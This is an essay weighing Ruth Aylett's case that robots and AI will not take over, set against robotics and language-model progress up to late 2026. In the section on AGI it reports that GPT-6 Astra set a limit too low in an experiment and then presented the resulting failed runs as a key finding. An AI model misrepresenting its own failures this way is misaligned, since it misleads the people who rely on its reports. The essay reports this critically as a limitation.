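# Ruth Aylett's case against fears of robot and AI takeover

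## Who Ruth Aylett is and why she thinks fiction misleads us about robots

Ruth Aylett (born 1951) is a British computer scientist and roboticist, now professor emeritus at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh. Most of her research is on robots and animated characters that interact socially with people. She has argued for years, in talks, interviews and popular writing, that robots are not going to take over the world. She and Patricia A. Vargas, also a computer science professor, made that case together in their book *Living with Robots: What Every Anxious Human Needs to Know* (2021).

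### Career and public writing

Aylett took a degree in mathematical economics at the London School of Economics and joined the computer company ICL as a trainee in 1976. She became interested in AI a few years later at Sheffield University, according to her Heriot-Watt University staff biography, *Ruth Aylett BSc, MBCS, CEng*. In 1989 she moved to an AI institute at Edinburgh University, then led the AI group at a national robotics centre in Salford for two years. There she worked on task planning, which means getting a machine to work out what actions to take and in what order. She then worked at the University of Salford until Heriot-Watt hired her in 2004.

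Her later projects were in affective computing, which she describes in an interview, Heriot-Watt University's *Ruth Aylett*, as "the ability to model and display emotion". Her program FearNot! used animated characters to teach children ways of coping with bullying. Two projects with European Union funding followed: LIREC (2007–12), on robot companions, and EMOTE (2012–16), on a robot tutor that would respond to a pupil's feelings. The dates are from her literary agency's biography, Graham Maw Christie's *Ruth Aylett*. Another project, SoCoRo, examined whether a robot could help autistic adults to read social signals. She has therefore spent much of her career building machines that people respond to as if they had feelings, and she knows from experience how little it takes to prompt that response.

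Her first popular book, *Robots: Bringing Intelligent Machines to Life?* (2002), was an illustrated history for readers of high-school age. In 2009 she and her colleague Greg Michaelson invited papers for a journal issue on "killer robots or friendly fridges". Heriot-Watt University's *Call for papers* contrasts the fear of "crazed super-brains" with the reality of "toasters that still burn the bread", a joke that anticipates much of her later case. She presented her show *The Robots Are Coming* at the Edinburgh Fringe in 2017. Another Fringe event, the talk "The Trouble with Robots...", has no firm date, but *The Trouble with Robots*, a notice from the organisers, Edinburgh Skeptics, credits her with nearly 30 years of research, which suggests the later 2010s.

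*Living with Robots* came out on 21 September 2021. Aylett and Vargas condensed it for the magazine *BBC Science Focus* in *Why there won't be a robot uprising any time soon*, an undated essay that advertises the book as "out now". Steve Tarter interviewed Aylett about the book in *Living With Robots*, an undated episode of his podcast Read Beat, and her son, the writer Owen Jones, interviewed her about it in *My mum on whether robots will take over the world*. When people tell her that robots will take over, she usually replies, according to Graham Maw Christie, that they might if they could do it "in about a couple of hours with no stairs".

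### What the words mean

The phrase "robot takeover" conflates being a robot with being autonomous. A robot is a machine with a body that senses its surroundings and reacts to changes in them. In *Living with Robots*, a journal review of the book, the ethicist Gabriela Arriagada Bruneau (2021) reports that Aylett and Vargas set a very similar minimum requirement. Autonomy is a machine's ability to choose its next action without a human operator. Its opposite is teleoperation, in which a person controls the machine from a distance.

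Much of today's AI, including large language models (LLMs) and AI agents, has no body and so is not a robot. An LLM is a neural network that has learned to predict text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on LLMs. An AI agent is a program, usually also built on an LLM, that uses software tools to pursue a goal through many steps. It might write and test code, or send email.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle about the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. A superintelligence would greatly exceed the best human minds in almost every field. Takeover, the outcome that the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns of, means AI systems gaining lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not robots are involved.

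The public often does not make these distinctions. In *Scary Robots*, a 2019 survey of public responses to AI, 42% of respondents could give a plausible definition of AI, and 25% took it to mean robots. A reader from that 25% could easily mistake a book about the limits of robots for one about the limits of AI.

### The case in outline

Aylett's case, most of which she shares with Vargas, rests on four claims. First, fiction has given people a false picture of robots, which leads them to fear an uprising. Second, bodies are hard to build and run, so real robots fall over, run down their batteries and struggle with stairs. Third, machines are competent only in narrow areas, so skill at chess or at answering simple questions does not carry over to messy everyday situations. Fourth, people remain responsible for what robots do, because people make them, deploy them and decide what they are for.

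The book appeared fourteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the record of Aylett's views since then is thin. *Embodied Conversational Agents* (M. P. Aylett, Lim, Pappa and colleagues, 2023), a conference paper with Ruth Aylett as the fifth of six authors, discusses talking animated characters for people with dementia but not LLMs or takeover. A database of her papers, *Ruth Aylett*, lists two reports on art and AI from 2023 and two more dementia papers from 2024. In an undated speaker profile, Holyrood's *Ruth Aylett*, she names the ethics of AI systems in public domains among her recent interests. Tarter's written summary of his interview does not mention LLMs. No detailed statement by her on LLMs has come to light, so it is unclear which of her 2021 arguments she would now change.

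Others made similar criticisms after ChatGPT's release. *Amplifying Limitations, Harms and Risks of Large Language Models* (2023) argues that attention to "science fiction-like scenarios" hides the technology's basic limitations and the harm it already causes. This resembles Aylett's argument, but it is not evidence of what she thinks about LLMs.

### Robots of the imagination

The first of the four claims concerns how people picture robots. Aylett and Vargas write that most people who hear the word "robot" think of a metal man like the Tin Man in *The Wizard of Oz*. When asked what robots they have encountered, the same people usually name a vacuum cleaner or a lawnmower. The mower needs a strip of tape around the grass to keep it on the lawn. The vacuum cleaner jams on Lego, and at least one has spread a puppy's mess over a wide area. Aylett and Vargas call the metal men "robots of the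 imagination", and these are the robots that are supposed to take everyone's jobs within fifteen years, or enslave humanity and then replace it.

Aylett thinks cinema has a lot to do with this. She told Tarter that "no film has ever used a real robot". At first actors wore costumes, as for R2D2. Then puppeteers operated the machines in films like *Short Circuit*, and studios now create them in post-production. A single counterexample would disprove her claim, and much depends on what counts as a robot. Arriagada Bruneau notes that most teleoperated machines would not count under the book's definitions. Still, Aylett's underlying point is sound, because film robots are human performances and watching them teaches people almost nothing about machines. Aylett and Vargas similarly advise people who see impressive robot videos to ask whether someone off camera is operating the robot.

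The stories are far older than film. The book's first chapter, "Why are we all so Scared of Robots?", begins with the Greek myth of Pygmalion, a sculptor whose statue came to life. That is a tale of wonder, whereas other stories express what the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov named the "Frankenstein complex", the fear that an artificial creature will turn on its creator. Aylett and Vargas trace this fear partly to the way people divide the world into an in-group, whose ideas and values they share, and an out-group, "the others", which includes robots. Arriagada Bruneau reports that, on this account, the whole discussion about living with robots is fundamentally a human affair.

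One of the book's cases partly fits the out-group idea. Children in a Japanese shopping centre abused a patrolling robot called Robovie 2. They were hostile to the robot, but they would presumably have kept their distance if they had expected it to rise up.

The notice for Aylett's Edinburgh Skeptics talk offers a less flattering explanation: people who expect robots to run the world and keep humans as pets may be "holding a mirror up to ourselves and our own bad behaviour". Humans have conquered and enslaved one another, and people who fear robots assume that a clever machine would want to do the same.

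Anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human qualities to things that lack them, underlies all of these. Aylett told Tarter that people are "wired" to treat anything that seems to have some autonomy as a social being. If it moves and looks "even vaguely humanoid", they credit it with human capabilities. The habit produces affection as readily as fear. Dementia patients stroke PARO, a robot seal with white fur and long eyelashes, and it wriggles and makes pleased noises. Aylett and Vargas say that clinical studies have found benefits.

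They also describe a novelty effect, in which people who have just met a social robot overlook its faults and overestimate what it can do. The impression fades as they get used to the robot. This is probably the best evidence for the first claim, because people can be seen making the mistake and then correcting it. It also fits the purpose of the book. According to the Publishers Weekly review *Living with Robots* (2021), the authors expect readers to be less afraid once they know what the machines "really are". *Are the robots taking over?* (2024) makes the related proposal that people's view of AI depends on how close they are to it, what they know about it and how the media frame it.

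It is less clear how far fiction fools people. M. P. Aylett and colleagues, Ruth Aylett among them, point out that people can believe and disbelieve at once. A child talks to a soft toy without taking it for a person, and adults do something similar at the theatre. If so, people can enjoy a film about a robot uprising without expecting one. The respondents in *Scary Robots* did know the story that AI would become more powerful than humans; of the eight narratives presented to them, only those about automation were better known. Most of the eight caused more concern than excitement. Yet respondents also felt that they had no control over AI's development, a worry that the Frankenstein complex does not explain, and some cited the power of corporations or governments.

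Aylett objects to people treating fiction as evidence, not to fiction itself. She enjoys science fiction, and in 2023 she and Michaelson published a fantasy novel, *Equinox*. In *Experiential AI* (2019), Hemment, Aylett and colleagues proposed that artists and scientists work together to "dispel the mystery of algorithms". This fits Luke Goode's view, in *Life, but not as we know it* (2018), that much popular coverage of AI is sensationalist but that the public needs "evocative stories" as a way into a technical debate.

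### Explaining a fear and refuting it

Even if Aylett is right that people fear robots because of films, tribal instincts and a weakness for anything with eyes, that doesn't show AI will never take over. Someone might worry about asteroids only because of a disaster film. That is a bad reason to worry, but an asteroid could still be on its way. Judging a belief true or false by where it came from is an error philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

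The origin of a belief does matter in one situation, when films are someone's only reason for expecting a robot uprising. Film-makers would depict uprisings whether or not real ones were possible, because audiences like them, so that person has no grounds for the belief and ought to drop it. That leaves the question open, and being confident that no takeover will happen requires further argument.

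Some people who hold the belief did not get it only from films. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), which examines the hidden assumptions behind such fears, recounts how a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" reached a speech to the European Parliament. It also describes how Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and prominent voice for that concern, became chair of a European Commission working group in October 2024. Bengio's standing does not prove him right, but if fear of AI were just an overestimate that wears off with familiarity, like the novelty effect, a leading AI researcher should be among the least likely to have it. The charge of projecting human vices onto machines also does not apply to Bostrom, whose argument does not depend on a machine having a human lust for power.

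The book's proposed remedy has a similar gap. Its publisher invites readers to see robots as "human-made artifacts rather than placeholders for our anxieties", and Aylett groups them with cars, planes and washing machines. But being made by people is a fact about robots' origin, and it doesn't limit what they can do. In *Robots are not just tools*, a reply to a set of principles that class robots as tools, Prescott argues that artificial intelligence "has no obvious ceiling at below-human level". Arriagada Bruneau liked the book but thought it missed an opportunity by passing too quickly over the singularity, which Aylett and Vargas present as the point where robots become "superior" to humans.

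Another problem is that Aylett and Vargas compare the robots of 2021 with predictions about the future. A vacuum cleaner that jams on Lego is weak evidence about machines fifteen years later. In *What about the weapons?*, an otherwise warm review for the *Morning Star*, Andy Hedgecock complained that the book's reassurances stem from its "focus on the very near future". To reassure anyone about a later date, Aylett and Vargas need reasons why real robots will be slow to match imagined ones. Their most detailed reasons concern the difficulty of giving a machine a working body.

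## Why bodies are hard for machines

Picking up a cup feels like a single action to a person, but a robot has to find the cup in its camera images, work out its own position in the room, choose a movement, stay upright, and grip the cup without dropping or crushing it. If it fails at any one of these, it can't pick up the cup. Aylett and Vargas devote four of their thirteen chapters to these problems.

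### From numbers to a cup

A camera gives a robot only numbers. A colour image 640 pixels wide and 480 high has 307,200 pixels, each with one number for red, one for green and one for blue. That makes 921,600 numbers, and no single one identifies an object such as a cup. At 30 images a second, the robot receives about 28 million numbers a second. Aylett and Vargas compare its task to reading an advertising billboard while seeing only individual coloured dots.

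The numbers are also noisy, which means they contain random errors. A camera pointed at a cup that nobody touches gives slightly different readings from one image to the next. Even perfect readings would not be enough to identify the cup. If someone draws the curtains, nearly all the numbers change though the cup stays the same, and a photograph of a cup can produce much the same numbers as a real one. In Arriagada Bruneau's account of the book, sensors give a robot data, but it needs information, which is still hard to get. In this example, the robot needs to know that the object is a cup, that it is within reach and that it is full of hot coffee.

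Aylett and Vargas also use this distinction to argue that internet access would not let robots pursue bigger goals and so become riskier, because a robot that cannot interpret what it downloads gains only more data. That was a fair point in 2021, but it is far weaker now that LLMs can interpret much of what is online.

### Position, movement and balance

A robot needs a map to work out its position, but it needs its position to draw the map. The usual solution, simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM), estimates both together. The robot estimates how far it has moved, for instance by measuring how far its wheels have turned, and predicts where a landmark such as a door frame should now appear. It compares the prediction with its sensor readings and corrects both its estimated position and its map. Errors build up because wheels slip, but the robot can remove much of this error when it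 returns to a place it has already mapped. The resulting map shows where obstacles are but not what they are, so a robot vacuum cleaner can have its position right to within centimetres and still drive over a puppy's mess.

To put its hand in an exact place at an exact angle, a robot must get six numbers right: three for the hand's position and three for the way it is turned. An arm with seven joints has seven angles to set, one more than necessary, so there is usually a continuous range of arm postures that put the hand in exactly the same place. A person's elbow can likewise swing while the palm rests flat on a table and the shoulder stays still. Engineers call this redundancy. It lets the arm reach around things, but the software must pick one posture out of infinitely many, perhaps the one that moves the joints least or keeps the elbow clear of a wall.

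A humanoid has many more joints to set. *Physical AI* (2026) counts 29 in one version of the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, excluding the hands: six in each leg, three at the waist and seven in each arm. Leaning from the waist extends the robot's reach but also shifts its weight, so it can use only postures that its feet can support. Balancing also makes it harder to see and aim. *CLIFT* (2026) points out that a G1 working at a table keeps moving its lower body to stay upright, which constantly changes the camera's view and the hand's position. In one task, the robot steadies a cup carrier with one hand and inserts a bottle with the other. A small error in the torso can make the bottle tilt or miss.

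Robots also struggle to handle objects, especially soft ones. In *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry*, the American humanoid maker Figure explains that a towel has no fixed shape to memorise and no single correct place to grip. In their book, Aylett and Vargas judged generalised object manipulation, roughly the ability to handle whatever objects turn up, to be "not anywhere near feasible today", a phrase Hedgecock quotes in his review.

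### Real robots in 2021

Aylett and Vargas write that real robots "all too often" lose their balance, fall downstairs and run out of power after an hour or two. Walking on two legs is tricky and uses a lot of power, so most designs had wheels. Factory robot arms worked well, but they stood in one place, and 90% of the cost of a factory that used them went on making their surroundings predictable enough. People still did all the fiddly assembly. Cleaning robots had not replaced human cleaners, partly because cleaners are more skilled than people often assume.

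Many machines that seem to have overcome these difficulties have human help. Bomb-disposal robots are entirely remote-controlled, because the operator is far more skilful than any robot and a mistake could set off the bomb. Mars rovers and underwater vehicles can do some things on their own, such as avoiding obstacles, but people still direct them. In *Why Robots Won't Be Taking Over the World Anytime Soon*, the journalist Nicole Kobie describes a robot parade at a London conference in 2023, where all the humanoids had wheels. At least one person followed every robot, and most of these people held what looked like a games controller.

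As a description of the robots of the time, this is hard to fault.

### Does intelligence need a body?

The claim that physical skill is hard to build into a machine is easy to confuse with the claim that intelligence depends on having a body.

Aylett and Vargas defend the claim about skill at length, but they lean towards the claim about intelligence too. They write that people underestimate how their intelligence is linked to physical interaction with the world, and that the intelligence of living creatures lies in coping with the world's messiness. By that standard Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was not really intelligent, because it could not move its own pieces.

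Moravec's paradox bears on both claims. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is comparatively easy to make computers do what people find hard, such as playing board games well, and extremely hard to make them do what a one-year-old does without effort, such as recognising a toy and grasping it. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has made these skills very good and largely automatic, and people don't notice how much work their brains are doing. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and it feels difficult because humans are not especially good at it. Roboticists still see the same pattern. "What comes naturally to humans is difficult for robots," Carolina Parada of Google DeepMind says in Google's *How we built the new family of Gemini Robotics models*.

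The paradox supports the claim about skill but not the claim about intelligence. It probably counts against the second claim, because half of the paradox is that machines can do some kinds of reasoning well without a working body. Human intelligence may well have grown out of bodily experience, but it doesn't follow that all intelligence must. People presumably began doing arithmetic by counting on their fingers, but calculators do it without fingers. Aylett and Vargas could reply that neither chess nor arithmetic is real intelligence. The claim would then depend on what "intelligence" means, and a machine without "real" intelligence might still do the things people worry about. LLMs, which have no bodies, are a much harder test for the claim than Deep Blue was.

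### From images to movements

The claim about skill was well founded in 2021, but robots have since improved a lot. Much of the progress comes from vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn visual information and instructions into motor commands (Google DeepMind, 2025). Engineers train these models largely on recorded examples of tasks, so a model learns to produce movements somewhat as an LLM learns to produce text. Nobody has to write a rule for recognising a cup or choosing an elbow angle. Google DeepMind announced its first Gemini Robotics models in March 2025.

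*CLIFT* adapted one of the later models to the G1. The model produces 1.6 seconds of movement, the robot carries it out, and the model starts again from new images. It sets target angles for the arms and hands, but gives only a speed and a heading for the lower body. To keep the robot balanced, a separate controller, trained by trial and error, determines what every joint should do. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the company trained the equivalent controller for its Helix 02 model entirely in simulation, across more than 200,000 parallel virtual environments. Training in simulation means that most of the falls happen without damaging a real robot.

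The start-up Physical Intelligence released another VLA model, π0.5, in April 2025. According to the company's *π0.5* (2025), the biggest challenge in robotics is generalization rather than agility. Generalization means doing even a simple task correctly in a new place or with new objects. A household robot has to do this in every new home, because homes differ. In one demonstration, π0.5 put dishes in the sink and wiped up a spill in a kitchen that was not in its training data.

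### Success rates in 2026

A robot's success depends heavily on how much it has practised the task. *RxBrain* (2026) tested robot arms on tasks they had trained for, with 100 trials of each. The arms succeeded in 97% of trials at setting a table, 95% at folding and storing glasses, and 68% at picking up trash. *HEIR* (2026) used more natural household scenes, where openly available models failed so badly that there was little point in measuring their results. The researchers then trained the models further on examples from the new setting (fine-tuning). After this, on 20 tasks of picking something up and putting it elsewhere, with three trials each, the best model succeeded 68% of the time and π0.5 succeeded 37% of the time.

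Figure has the most impressive result in unfamiliar homes. In September 2026 it tested its humanoids, running a model called Helix 2.5, on tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed in 30 rented homes around San Francisco. The robots had trained on these tasks elsewhere, but never in these homes or with these toys, towels and bedding. The scoring was strict. According to a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, the robots had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying task, got no credit for half-finished jobs, and failed a trial if a person stepped in even once for safety. They succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 凤凰网's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026).

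Figure also tested a version of the model that had the same task training but had not first learned from Index, the company's large dataset of human behaviour. It succeeded in 9% of trials. The gap between 9% and 56% is more important for judging the future than the 56% itself, because it suggests that much of the clumsiness of home robots came from a lack of data. Robots had nothing like the internet text that LLMs learned from. Index now grows by about 35 minutes of human activity every second, equivalent to 2,100 people recording themselves around the clock.

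Roboticists disagree about how far this will go. The journalist James Vincent, who had toured humanoid makers, said on Science Friday's *What's The Reality Behind The Humanoid Robot Hype?* (2025) that some expected more data to improve robots as it had improved LLMs, while others were very sceptical. Figure's result nine months later supports the optimists, at least for three chores.

Robots' fingers lag behind the rest of their bodies. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) describes how a humanoid called Apollo 2, controlled by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, could walk to a table, pick up a watering can and put it in a bin on a low shelf. She concedes that the robot needs to move faster. Google DeepMind's own figures, discussed in eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2*, show 89.6% success at precise insertion with a two-fingered gripper but only 40%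 at sealing a ziplock bag with a five-fingered hand. Version 2.5 followed in November 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* describes it as having "human-level dexterity" but gives no success rates.

### Which of the 2021 limits remain

No robot can yet handle whatever it finds in any home, so the book's judgement about object manipulation has not been fully disproved. Developers who use Physical Intelligence's latest models still upload their own data and fine-tune for each application, according to the company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026). But "not anywhere near feasible" is no longer accurate now that a robot can finish more than half of its chores in strangers' homes. This change took five years, so Hedgecock's complaint that the book focuses on the very near future looks justified.

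Walking has improved too. When Vincent shoved an Apollo humanoid hard in the chest with a padded broom handle, it staggered, swung its arms and recovered its balance. A fall is still dangerous, because these machines are heavy enough to crush a pet. Batteries have improved less. Blake (2026), in *Four Key Roadblocks for Humanoid Robot Deployment in 2026*, puts a humanoid's running time at two to four hours, while factory shifts last eight to twelve.

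Robots still do their most reliable work in predictable surroundings. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, a Figure humanoid moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts over about 1,250 hours, according to Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. BMW added safety barriers and partitions for the robot. Xinhua reports in *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) that a robot in a trial at a Chinese electronics manufacturer completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. Another maker's robots separate pieces of fabric with 97% success, but that figure covers one type of fabric and one category of product. The company's general manager, Lou Lingtong, says humanoids cannot yet run a whole production flow without people.

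Few humanoids are in use, but the number is rising. In December 2025 Vincent estimated that American companies had perhaps a dozen working in factories. Figure alone has since placed 40 of its newer model at the BMW plant, according to Sacra's *Figure AI*, and a Chinese government programme aims to have the capacity to deploy on the order of 10,000 by the end of 2026.

Aylett and Vargas's advice to ask who is operating the robot in a video is still sound. Vincent warned that companies edit their videos selectively and that a person in a virtual-reality headset may be controlling the machine. Even a robot that performs a perfect backflip on its own may be what Nvidia's director of robotics calls a "blind gymnast", unable to adapt to its surroundings. But some companies now advertise the human help. The company 1X is taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 home robot, and Salvador notes that owners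 will be able to book a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated jobs. Companies also hope to train AI to do the work itself, using data from human-controlled robots in homes. If that succeeds, teleoperation, which Aylett and Vargas cite as a sign of robots' limits, will have helped robots overcome those limits.

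## Narrow competence and the test set by large language models

Aylett and Vargas argue that even a robot with a dependable body would be good at only a few things. In 2021 they applied this idea of narrow competence to chess programs, factory arms and chatbots. Large language models have since become a much harder test of it.

### Closed worlds and niches

Aylett and Vargas deny that Deep Blue was really intelligent, partly because chess is a closed world, with a limited set of moves and fixed rules for when a player may make each one. Deep Blue searched through the legal moves and the possible sequences of replies, examining roughly 200 million positions a second. It scored positions using factors such as the value of the pieces and the safety of the king, then chose the move that led to the best score it could force. This method doesn't work in a kitchen, where nobody can list all the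 possible moves.

A factory is a closed world that engineers have to build, and building it accounts for 90% of the cost. Robot arms succeed there because people have removed the situations the arms couldn't handle. PARO, the robot seal, succeeds in a niche for a similar reason. It needs to do little more than respond to stroking and turn towards voices it recognises. Arriagada Bruneau notes that other people might dislike some features that suit dementia patients.

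Aylett and Vargas see intelligence as the ability to cope with a messy world, so they think mastering a narrow task brings a machine no closer to intelligence. For example, a program that learns to win at chess is no closer to being able to make breakfast.

The argument from narrow competence is right about Deep Blue, PARO and factory arms. It is weaker as a forecast, because it generalises from machines that were each built for a single purpose. It would not apply to a method that produced many skills at once.

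### What the authors expected of chatbots

Aylett and Vargas thought language technology fitted the same pattern. Home speech systems worked reasonably well for looking things up, but they "run out of steam" beyond question and answer. Because the systems had no real understanding of language, they could get questions badly wrong, and nobody should rely on them for emergency health information. Hedgecock quotes the book's prediction that speech and language abilities would be "limited — for the foreseeable future".

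The book also says that researchers "do not currently have any idea" how to make a robot with AGI. Hedgecock gives two reasons from the book: intelligence has no widely accepted definition, and existing technology cannot reproduce the flexibility of human behaviour or the complexity of the nervous system. The book argues that internet access would not let robots pursue larger goals, partly because of the gap between data and information. Arriagada Bruneau reports its other reason, that robots are bad at changing their plans and goals.

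The description fit the smart speakers of 2021. But GPT-3, which OpenAI had released a year earlier, could translate, answer questions and write simple code, often from only a few examples.

### How one model came to do many things

During training, an LLM receives a passage of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which can be parts of words.) If it gave the actual next word a probability of *p*, its penalty is −ln *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The training software adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the penalty slightly smaller, then repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

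Predicting words is a less narrow task than it sounds, because people write about nearly everything. *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity*, Harish Tayyar Madabushi's University of Bath post from February 2025, gives the example of a recipe. To write the next step well, a model must take account of the earlier steps, the dish and the ingredients. Predicting computer code or legal advice well requires other skills, and a model acquires them all through the same training.

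Developers then train the model on examples of people's instructions and good responses. They also use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which software rewards the model for success, for instance when its code passes a test. To make an agent, they put the model in a loop. The model writes a command, such as one to open a web page, and a program carries it out and adds the result to the text from which the model produces its next command.

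One model can now do work that once needed separate programs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a single model that fills in online forms, updates customer records, analyses scientific data and tests software. The model also did well on ARC-AGI-3, which puts AI systems into unfamiliar game environments. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation reports, in a comment OpenAI published, that the model used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Each game is a closed world, but Deep Blue could not have learned any game besides chess.

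### Freelance work

Games are still very different from paid work. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in 23 kinds of work including architecture, game development and audio production. The median project had taken 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the written brief and the files, and three people then compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent succeeds if most of them judge that its work meets the brief at least as well and that a reasonable client would accept it.

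In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Many failures were crude, such as corrupt files or 8-second videos when the client wanted 8 minutes. The few successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and gathering data from the web. This was close to what Aylett and Vargas would have predicted.

The best score then rose to 16.1% by July 2026, according to the Chinese report *AI打工大排行* (新智元, 2026). In November, Claude Fable 5.2 raised it to 41.3%, according to a table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The same table lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%.

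Better models explain only part of the rise. By July the testers had added a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction, and they allowed the top model up to $150 of computing per project. The scores are therefore not strictly comparable, but testing a system that checks its own work is still a fair way to measure what AI systems can do.

Mazeika and colleagues explain why this differs from earlier automation. The electronic calculator took over the work of people who did sums for a living, but it could not also do the jobs they moved to next, whereas an AI with general skills might. The index leaves out a lot, including physical work, teamwork and anything that requires talking to the client, and the best agent completes only about two-fifths of the projects. Even so, it is no longer reasonable to say that such a system has "run out of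 steam" beyond question and answer.

### Mathematics as a closed world

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and states that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, specialists certified it as correct in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after confirming that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis and running it through several independent checkers.

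Aylett could fairly answer that this is like chess. Lean has fixed rules, and software can check whether a step is legal, which also makes mathematics well suited to training by trial and error. But I don't think the comparison is enough to defend her general claim.

A proof can introduce new definitions and intermediate claims at any point, so there are far more possible next steps than in chess. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas a Claude model also holds the top score on the Remote Labor Index.

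### How close is AGI?

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026) defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. This definition excludes physical work and most dealings with other people. He considers Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI under it, or "Jagged AGI", because it still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks.

In one test, Mollick asked Fable to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable produced material on 35 major works, and Mollick found no major errors. But its first version was a dull course website with tests, and its second was a children's game about ringing bells. It fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick complained.

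The research group Epoch AI found similar weaknesses when it tested whether AI could do its own staff's jobs. The test covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the requirements on average, and that a human employee would have had to revise the same work. Models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and then presented those failures as a key finding. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the newer models given the test in November met the standard for employees.

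Aylett and Vargas are still right that nobody has built a robot with AGI, but their reasons for thinking AGI is remote have held up less well. Developers have made far more general systems even though there is still no agreed definition of intelligence and LLMs do not reproduce the human nervous system. Researchers now have a method that keeps widening the range of things a machine can do, though nobody knows whether it will cover the full range.

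### What agents do with internet access

The argument about internet access has held up worst. OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that work through their users' accounts. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that the company opened them to a cheaper subscription tier in December 2026. They can sign in to websites with stored passwords, according to Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026), and users can approve purchases inside ChatGPT.

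*OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) describes how an AI agent helped the journalist Casey Newton complete an insurance broker's form by finding his lease, researching city websites and checking budget documents. This is the step from data to information that Aylett and Vargas thought was missing. The agent had to work out which facts the form required, where they might be and which parts of each document mattered.

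Mollick gave Fable the much larger goal of launching a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a service to tell equipment sales reps which park and water projects local governments were planning. It then read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. Mollick stopped it before launch, so nobody knows whether it could have run the business. Fable estimated the chance of success at 20–40%.

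Mollick set the goal, and so far people normally set the goals for agents. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* does advertise agents that take on "ongoing responsibilities" and find ways to help before the user asks, such as spotting a price cut and starting a refund request once the user approves. But Aylett and Vargas's argument was about ability. They thought a robot could not make enough sense of the internet to pursue larger goals, and agents now can.

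### Wrong answers and instructions

Aylett and Vargas's warning about wrong answers has held up better. In 2025 Tayyar Madabushi still cited the problem of hallucination, in which an LLM writes fluent but false text. Mollick thinks such simple errors no longer explain where Fable 5.2 falls short of people, but GPT-6 Astra's misreading of its own failed runs shows that a leading model can still present a mistake as a discovery.

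Another criticism, from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, supports Aylett's side. He argues that people see AI perform very well in language and wrongly assume it is as good at everything else. That is a good reason to distrust an impressive conversation, but it has less force against the Remote Labor Index, where evaluators judge the finished work.

Tayyar Madabushi goes further and concludes that LLMs pose no existential threat. He attributes their apparent reasoning to a combination of memory, fluency and in-context learning, in which a model completes a task by following examples in its prompt. He argues that such systems need explicit instructions for all but the simplest tasks, so they lack the autonomy that people fear. He allows that a completely different technology might be dangerous.

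The models of 2026 do not fit this well. Mollick asked Fable, in a single prompt, to turn a small USB keyboard into a game console, a task for which he knew of no public instructions. Fable read the code of two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to use the lights and the knob, and wrote six games that worked at the first attempt. Clear instructions still help, as the Auden course and Epoch's open-ended tasks show, but the need for them is now a matter of degree.

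The reasoning also has a gap, because knowing where an ability came from doesn't establish its limits. The post does not consider what reinforcement learning adds. A system that follows instructions can still cause harm, since an instruction such as "Launch a business to make me money" leaves almost every decision to the machine.

### Performance and understanding

Aylett and Vargas could accept all these results and still deny that LLMs understand anything. Arriagada Bruneau reports that they think chatbots manipulate the form of language without grasping its meaning. Their book also discusses the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People pass in questions, and he uses the rulebook to produce answers that read like a native speaker's. Searle concluded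 that following rules for symbols is not enough for understanding.

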